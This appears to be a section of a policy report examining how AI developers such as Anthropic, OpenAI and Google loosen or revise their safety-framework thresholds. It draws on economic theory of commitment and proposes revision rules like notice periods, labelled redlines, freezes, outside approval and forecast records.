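| Australian standards, November 2026 (planned) | Incident | – | Tighter | – | Tighter | Tighter | Tighter |

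### Do thresholds loosen as models approach them?

Anthropic's AI research threshold fits this suspicion best. The company removed the lower level just after it became hard to rule out that a model had crossed it. It raised the remaining level in July, when its own estimate was just below that level.

The April rewording was mixed, but Anthropic's decision to measure the pace of AI progress instead of researchers' productivity made a large difference. Cotra has since estimated the gap between these measures. Progress depends on computing power as well as better algorithms, so doubling the overall pace means improving algorithms two to three times as fast. Better algorithms in turn depend on experiments as well as labour. If experiments and labour matter about equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that two-to-threefold increase, or four to nine times. Allowing for good ideas becoming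 harder to find, Cotra arrives at roughly tenfold, with wide uncertainty, so a threshold of doubled productivity would have come much earlier.

An innocent explanation is that staff study a definition closely only when they have to apply it. If so, they should find some thresholds too high and others too low. Anthropic's biology revision in May loosened the threshold in one way and tightened it in another, because it required more help from the model but included weapons that are less deadly. But no company in the table is known to have clearly lowered a threshold that one of its own models was about to reach.

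OpenAI is the best counterexample. It kept its Critical threshold for hacking unchanged as Astra approached, then declared that Astra had met it. In November, Anthropic also declared its research threshold met, under the looser wording. The pattern holds for one threshold at one company, where it probably delayed the finding that the threshold had been met. There are too few other cases to generalize further.

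### More discretion, but more reporting?

The first half of this hypothesis has the strongest support in the table. Eight of the 12 company rows show more discretion, and only two show less. The eight cover all three leading developers and every kind of starting point, including numbers that staff could not justify and promises that the company could have kept.

The second half holds mainly for Anthropic, which accounts for all three company rows that show more openness. It replaced fixed duties with published reports in version 3.0, and to a lesser extent in 2.0. OpenAI became less open in 2025, and Google's revisions changed its openness little. Both companies still published long reports on Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, and laws in California and Europe have made some reporting compulsory. So reporting has expanded across the industry, but mostly outside the revisions that gave companies more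 discretion.

### Do incidents change practice before they change text?

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI quickly cut off its research models' internet access and paused some training, but it had not changed its framework by December. Governments can change little except written rules, and they took longer to act. Australia announced its standards two months after learning of the Medicare breach, with legislation to follow in 2027. The EU's ban on apps that make fake nude images took effect most of a year after the Grok scandal.

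This supports the hypothesis, but only one of these incidents tests it inside a company. The gap also doesn't seem limited to incidents. Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks without changing its policy, and Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay.

A simpler reason may explain both cases. A developer can do more than its framework requires without revising it, but to do less than a clear rule requires, it has to revise, reinterpret or break the rule. The documents therefore tend to show loosening but often omit tightening that occurs only in practice. The table, like any comparison of texts, probably makes developers look more lax than they have been. It also lists no breaches, and including any would make developers look worse.

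## Which rules for revision would keep commitments credible?

Developers need to be able to change their commitments, because some thresholds will turn out to be set at the wrong level. But if a developer can change a commitment whenever it becomes a burden, nobody has much reason to rely on it. Economists have studied this conflict since the 1970s, mostly in central banking, and some of their results bear on how much discretion an AI developer should have.

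### Promises that stop paying off

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government can make the best available choice at every moment and still end up worse off than if it had followed a fixed rule. Economists call this time inconsistency. In one of the paper's examples, a government doesn't want anyone to build houses on a flood plain, so its policy is not to pay for dams there. But people can see that once the houses exist, protecting them will be worth the money, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. A law against building there would have prevented this.

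They applied similar reasoning to inflation. In their model, unemployment falls only when prices rise faster than people expected, so a government is always tempted to create a little surprise inflation. People learn to expect it, so the country gets higher inflation without lower unemployment.

A promise to pause works much like the promise not to build dams. Its benefits come early, when researchers join the company because of the promise and rivals copy it. By the time a pause is due, the developer has already had most of those benefits, and what remains is mostly the drawbacks. Kydland and Prescott add that even a policymaker who considers the whole future faces this problem, because they cannot change what people expected in the past. Careful and well-meaning leaders could therefore face it too.

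### An escape clause that costs something to use

A completely fixed rule would also be a mistake, since nobody can foresee every war, bank run or new technology. *Why Do Institutions Matter?* (Lohmann, 2003) draws on a 1992 model in which a government appoints a central banker who is tougher on inflation than it is. The government can escape the rule by overruling or dismissing the banker, but doing so damages it politically.

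Suppose the government loses 10 units if it overrules the banker. If it would gain only 4 by doing so, it does nothing. If a severe recession raises the gain to 15, the banker foresees being overruled and concedes just enough to reduce the remaining gain to 10. The government therefore never has to overrule the banker, and policy changes only in unusual circumstances.

The penalty for revising a commitment has to come from an audience that notices the change and can impose one. Voters can remove a government, but few will follow a technical excuse, while the experts who can follow it have less power. AI developers have similar audiences. Most news coverage in February 2026 said that Anthropic had abandoned its main safety pledge, while GovAI's researchers studied the new policy and viewed it more favourably. Experts like these are better at telling good revisions from bad ones, but they can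 do little to a developer that ignores them.

An escape clause can also help cause the situation it was written for. If rivals expect a developer to use its competitor clause, they have less reason to hold back, and their behaviour then gives the developer grounds to use it.

### How much discretion is best?

*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) models a person who wants to save but expects to be tempted to overspend. The person may also have a genuine need to spend more, which nobody else can verify. When making the plan, the person values spending *c* and saving *k* at θU(c) + W(k), where θ is how great the need turns out to be. When the time comes, the person acts on θU(c) + βW(k). If β is 0.7, the future counts for 70% as much as it did in the plan.

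Flexibility is worth more when θ varies a lot, and less when β is low, because the person will then misuse it. The best plan always includes a minimum level of saving, and under certain conditions it needs no other rule. In *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005) found a similar result for central banks, where the best rule in their model is a cap on inflation. The bank should have less discretion as temptation grows relative to the importance of its private information, and none in the extreme case.

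For an AI developer, θ could represent how badly a threshold fits what staff have learned, and β how much weight they still give to safety when a launch is close. Staff probably learn most about a threshold as a model approaches it, but that is also when they are most tempted to move it. The theory therefore can't determine how much discretion they should have then without some estimate of how much they learn and how tempted they are. It does support setting a minimum level of protection and letting the developer decide how much to add, as Anthropic's promise to keep at least its ASL-3 protections does.

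Amador and colleagues point out that the conflict would disappear if an outsider could verify the person's need, because the plan could allow more spending whenever the need was real. This is a good argument for giving evaluators access to developers' internal evidence. The more evaluators can confirm, the less a developer can justify its discretion by saying that only its own staff know the facts.

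### How much can an outsider infer from a revision?

Suppose 40 of every 100 thresholds are too cautious, and the developer always revises those. The other 60 are right but burdensome to follow, and the developer revises half of them anyway. An outsider can see that the developer has revised a threshold but not whether it was too cautious. In the last column, an independent reviewer blocks 80% of the unjustified revisions.

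| | Revisions without a reviewer | Revisions with a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold was too cautious (40) | 40 | 40 |
| Threshold was right but costly (60) | 60 × 0.5 = 30 | 30 × 0.2 = 6 |
| Total | 70 | 46 |
| Chance that a revision was justified | 40 ÷ 70 = 57% | 40 ÷ 46 = 87% |

The reviewer also helps the honest developer, because people have more reason to believe the developer's explanation. If the developer had instead revised every costly threshold without a reviewer, the chance would be 40 ÷ 100, or 40%. The outsider would have guessed the same before seeing any revision, so the revision would provide no information.

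The result depends heavily on the assumed share of thresholds that were too cautious. If only 10 in 100 were, the chance that a revision was justified would be 18% without a reviewer (10 ÷ 55) and 53% with one (10 ÷ 19).

In practice, reviewers also block some justified revisions, which the example leaves out. If a reviewer blocked a quarter of them, ten overcautious thresholds would stay in place and the chance would fall slightly, to 83% (30 ÷ 36). The example also includes no thresholds that are too lax and no revisions that fix one problem while creating another. It counts every error equally, although one wrongly raised threshold for biological weapons could do more harm than ten needless delays.

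It also assumes that the developer behaves the same way with or without a reviewer. A real developer might stop proposing revisions and reinterpret the old wording instead, or set its thresholds higher from the start. An outsider can also only judge revisions they notice.

### Climate pledges that should only get stronger

The 2015 Paris Agreement has a rule about the direction of revisions. Countries set their own climate pledges and submit new ones every five years, and each new pledge "will represent a progression" beyond the last. A country may also adjust its current pledge at any time to make it more ambitious. The agreement has no penalty for a weak pledge.

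Many governments followed the rule in the first round. The European Union raised its planned emissions cut for 2030 from 40% to 55%, and Japan raised its own from 26% to 46%. But Brazil weakened its pledge without appearing to. In December 2020 it kept its target of cutting emissions to 43% below their 2005 level by 2030, but raised its estimate of 2005 emissions from about 2.1 billion tonnes to 2.8 billion. That let it emit about 1.6 billion tonnes in 2030 instead of 1.2 billion. Brazil went back to roughly the original limit in 2023, after a change of government.

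Countries also missed deadlines or left the agreement. Only about a dozen of the 195 parties submitted their next pledges by the February 2025 deadline. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. So the rule has held fairly well for the headline numbers of countries that took part, but it couldn't make countries take part or keep their pledges.

AI developers could get around such a rule as Brazil did. Several thresholds for AI research compare progress with a past or hypothetical rate, so a developer can keep the words "twice as fast" but change the baseline. A ban on loosening also prevents developers from correcting thresholds that are too cautious, so all 40 in the worked example would stay in place. Developers who knew they could never loosen a commitment would probably make weaker ones to begin with.

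### Inflation targets that central banks missed or moved

Central banks have more freedom to explain themselves. From 1973, Germany's Bundesbank announced a yearly target for growth in the money supply and regularly missed it. Lohmann argues that the bank kept its reputation because it explained each miss to specialists who understood the reasons.

Other countries have loosened the target itself. Doing so under pressure doesn't necessarily destroy a commitment. New Zealand set its first inflation target at 0–2% in 1990. A new coalition government and the central bank's governor widened it to 0–3% in December 1996, soon after inflation had gone above 2%. They published the new agreement, and inflation stayed far below the levels of the 1980s, when it had exceeded 15%.

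Brazil's central bank made a much larger change. After a currency crisis pushed inflation to 12.5% in 2002, the bank published an open letter in January 2003 that raised that year's target from 4% to 8.5%. The letter broke the new target into three parts: the original 4 points, 1.7 points for increases in regulated prices, and 2.8 points for two-thirds of the inflation carried over from the previous year. Anyone who disagreed with the target could therefore see which part to dispute. Inflation in 2003 was 9.3%, above even the raised target, but it was down to 3.1% by 2006.

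Keeping a target unchanged doesn't guarantee credibility either. Turkey's central bank kept a 5% inflation target from 2012 to 2022 and missed it every year. The president dismissed three of the bank's governors between 2019 and 2021, and inflation passed 85% in October 2022.

A central bank can't easily hide a missed inflation target, because inflation figures come out every month and people also notice prices in shops. AI developers, however, run most of their own capability tests and decide how much to publish. An open letter like Brazil's would be useful from a developer too, but outsiders would need a way to check its numbers.

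### The case for broad discretion

Karnofsky argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* for treating safety policies as "works in progress rather than sacred cows". One argument against strict revision rules is that the first thresholds were based on guesses about models that did not exist, tests that nobody had tried and a political situation that soon changed. If those guesses were wrong, strict rules would make staff spend their time meeting poor requirements instead of reducing the risks they had since discovered.

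Drake Thomas of Anthropic, whom Mowshowitz quotes, felt something like grief for the spirit of the 2023 policy but still thinks its approach was bad. In his view, precise thresholds that trigger fixed safeguards lead companies to set the wrong priorities and distort how they think about risk. He sees it as a partial success that Anthropic tried precise if-then commitments voluntarily and found that they worked poorly before any government had locked them into law. He wants critics to focus more on whether a policy makes people safer and less on whether it has changed.

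Penalties for revising a promise also fall hardest on the companies that promised most. One reader of Mowshowitz's post complained that people were punishing Anthropic for breaking its safety promises more than they punished OpenAI for never taking safety seriously. Whether or not the complaint is fair to OpenAI, other companies can conclude from the reaction that vague promises are safest, because they will never have to revise them. Strict revision rules could therefore lead companies to write stable frameworks that are nearly useless.

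Discretion can also make developers more careful. No threshold required Anthropic to hold back its Mythos-class models or delay training their successor. A company that had to defend every departure from its written policy might hesitate to take such steps, especially if people would treat them as permanent.

These are strong reasons to let developers change the content of their commitments, but much weaker reasons to let them decide alone, at the last minute, or without saying clearly what changed. Sam Bowman of Anthropic described the February revision as an attempt to work out which firm commitments have the most leverage in a less promising environment. Oliver Habryka replied that nobody can find this out by making firm commitments and then exchanging them for others. Karnofsky cites public anger as a reason to avoid hard commitments, but Mowshowitz says that anger was how people enforced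 them.

The worry about vague promises is the hardest to answer. It means a good revision rule should place little burden on a developer with a good reason for the change, and much more on one without.

### Notice and labels

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) asked developers not to change their policies in a "rushed or opaque way". A fixed notice period would make this request more specific. For example, a rule could require developers to publish the exact wording of any looser policy 30 days before it takes effect.

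Requiring 30 days' wait before a revision takes effect would make it harder to lower a standard just in time for a launch. Anthropic narrowed its protection against insiders on May 14, 2025 and released Claude Opus 4 on May 22. Under a 30-day rule, the new wording would not have applied until June 13, so the company would have had to meet the old standard at launch or delay the release by 22 days.

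The wait is a burden even when the revision is sensible, and it may reveal when a company plans to release a model. But some burden may be useful, because a developer with a strong reason for a change should be more willing to wait than one with a weak reason. *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”* (Ambrus and Egorov, 2013) made a similar point when it corrected the 2006 savings paper, showing that the best arrangement can include a penalty that benefits nobody. Revisions that tighten a commitment should take effect at once.

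A developer could get round the notice rule by claiming an emergency, by announcing a loosening long before it needs one, or by announcing a rewrite without publishing the new wording, as OpenAI did in August 2026. But notice only gives critics time to object and doesn't stop the change. The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time after giving the required year's notice.

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) proposes that developers provide a redline that lists every material change to a commitment and labels whether it loosens or tightens the commitment. Readers could then check the list against the text. Zhu compared 12 pairs of successive framework versions and examined whether the companies' own accounts identified the changes.

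Eight of the 12 pairs came with some account of the changes. Those eight contained 392 material changes, and for 64% of them, readers could not have learned from the account which commitment had changed and in which direction. The accounts covered about half of these only in general terms, for example by saying that requirements had become less prescriptive, and omitted the rest. Across all 12 pairs, three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Companies failed to identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

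The exact figures are uncertain. Zhu wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases, while AI models did much of the coding and all of the independent checks. The checkers often disagreed about whether an account had identified a change fully or only in part. But they largely agreed on whether a change was material and on its direction, and a second set of models produced similar overall rates.

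A labelled list would take some staff time, even for a rewrite such as version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in which Zhu counted 86 material changes. Its purpose is to make a company admit in writing when it is promising less. An ordinary redline isn't enough. The one for version 3.1 marked all five material changes but didn't show whether two of them strengthened or weakened the policy.

Developers could still describe a loosening as a clarification. When Google removed the factor of two from its AI research threshold, it said it had "sharpened" its capability levels. A company can also move a promise to another document, or replace a file without giving it a new version number. Zhu found nine such replacements, two of which made material changes. A useful rule would therefore cover every published copy and require companies to say where they had moved any promise.

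### Freezes and outside approval

**Companies could be barred from loosening a commitment when their models are near a capability threshold.** No one seems to have formally proposed this rule. Mowshowitz comes closest when he writes that openly breaking a commitment early is much better than silently changing the policy just before a release. This rule would go further and prohibit even open loosening. It would have stopped Anthropic from raising its AI research threshold in July 2026.

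A rule against revising a threshold when a model is close to it would apply when the temptation to weaken the threshold is greatest, but also when staff are learning the most about whether it makes sense. A better version would let staff revise the threshold for future models while the old wording still applied to the model that is already close. Staff could then correct a mistake without also deciding whether a nearly finished model may go ahead.

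A developer could get around a freeze on threshold changes by disputing what counts as close to the threshold, or by loosening the threshold just before the freeze begins. Suppose the freeze starts when a model's time horizon, as measured by METR, reaches half the threshold. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a model will reach the threshold 3.6 months later. A developer that plans its releases a year ahead could loosen the threshold before the freeze starts. To prevent this, the freeze would have to start much earlier, or depend on the developer's own forecasts, which the developer could adjust.

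**Outside approval.** The reviewer in the worked example raised the chance that a revision was justified from 57% to 87%. Few developers have proposed such a review for changes to their frameworks, but METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) includes a related rule. Before the draft's hypothetical developer uses a model at the AI research threshold internally, both a governance board and an outside organisation should approve the case that the model is safe. Developers could require the same approval before loosening a commitment.

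Whoever approves a revision needs the power to refuse and a reason to use it. Germany's central government could not change the Bundesbank's legal status without the agreement of the upper house of parliament, which the regional governments controlled. Lohmann notes that those governments paid little attention to inflation, but they guarded their right to appoint most of the bank's council. Their veto made changes slow and difficult but not impossible. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a much weaker check, because the board only has to consult it.

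Requiring outside approval has the biggest drawbacks of these rules. A reviewer could wrongly block a good revision, or take so long that a dangerous gap in a policy goes unfixed. Anthropic has argued that no well-established organisations can do wider external reviews. GovAI answers that a promise to work with such organisations would encourage people to set them up.

A developer could choose a friendly reviewer, withhold evidence, or reinterpret the text to avoid revising it. To prevent the last of these, the reviewer would also have to approve any new interpretation that required less of the developer. This would cover cases like OpenAI's reading of its misalignment rule in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute.

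### Conditions, expiry dates and forecasts

A policy can specify in advance what would justify weakening it. In 2023, METR set out such conditions for a developer whose rivals were racing ahead. The developer could continue past its limits only if it believed the risk from others was unacceptably high and had tried everything else to prevent it, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the government that it was using the exception and that its own work was no longer safe.

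Conditions like these stop a developer from treating an ordinary commercial problem as an emergency. They also let rivals and lawmakers see what might happen, so nobody has to guess how firm the promise is. But the people who write them have to predict the future, as they do when choosing thresholds. If something unforeseen happens, the developer must either follow a bad rule or break the conditions.

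The easiest way for a company to avoid these conditions is to change them. Anthropic could change the emergency condition in its first policy as easily as any other, and did so a year later with the broader competitor clause. The conditions will last only if they are harder to change than the rest of the policy.

**Automatic expiry.** A commitment could have an end date, as laws often do, which would force the developer to decide whether it still meant what it had written. This idea has no obvious advocate among the people who write about safety frameworks. Lohmann offers some support for it with the German engineering term *Sollbruchstelle*, a part designed to break under stress so that the rest of the machine survives. OpenAI, for example, might have reconsidered its promise of outside audits sooner if that promise had had an end date.

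For safety commitments, though, expiry is probably the worst of the seven rules. A developer that wanted to drop a promise could let it lapse without voting or giving a reason. The expiry date might also fall just before a major launch. Or a developer could renew every commitment each year without reading it, and the rule would achieve nothing.

End dates would work better on each loosening of a commitment than on the commitment itself. If a developer lowered a safeguard because a rival had none, the old safeguard would return after perhaps six months unless the developer showed that the reason still applied. This would suit competitor clauses well, because rivals' conduct can change quickly. The developer might still renew the exception every time, but it would have to defend each renewal in public.

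Developers could publish a list of the forecasts behind each commitment, with dates and probabilities. An entry might read, "70% chance that no model of ours meets this threshold before January 2028." When a developer revised a commitment, it would have to say which forecast had failed and by how much. This would add to METR's example framework, which has the developer estimate when its models may reach higher risk levels and reassess the framework at least once a year.

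Outsiders now have to piece this together from interviews and blog posts. Bowman, for example, wrote of the February revision that Anthropic had "misjudged what the environment would look like at this point". That admission is honest, but it came after the event, and nobody can compare it with a specific prediction. A record would make it harder to invent a reason for a revision afterwards. Over several years it could also provide real figures to replace the invented ones in the worked example, such as how often thresholds turn out to be too cautious.

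Precise forecasts could reveal a company's plans to its rivals and might cause legal trouble if the company sells shares. A developer could also write ranges so wide that no result would count as a failure, or record only the forecasts it was sure of. An evaluator could reduce both problems if it kept a sealed copy to publish later and could reject forecasts too vague to test.

### Who would adopt these rules?

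Even supporters of broad discretion could accept the labelled list and the forecast record, because both leave a developer free to revise any commitment. They would help experts judge the developer's reasons, but would not stop a developer that was willing to accept the criticism. Requiring outside approval could stop it, though the wait for approval would be worth it mainly for thresholds and safeguards that protect against the most severe harms. Delaying when a revision takes effect for the model nearest a threshold would constrain the developer more than the list and record but less than outside approval, and would not need a permanent outside body.

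A developer that adopts any of these rules voluntarily can also repeal it, as Anthropic did with its duty to publish new versions before they took effect. At a minimum, the developer should have to observe a notice period before removing it, and get an outside approver's consent before taking away that approver's powers.

Zhu would require the labelled list by law, because the existing duties in California and Europe to explain a revision don't require a developer to identify each change. Companies' accounts of their revisions were no more complete after California's law took effect than before, although eight pairs of documents are too few to measure the law's effect. The EU's AI Office could start checking revisions without a new law. It already receives every signatory's updates, so its staff could compare the versions and ask about any loosening that the changelog left out.
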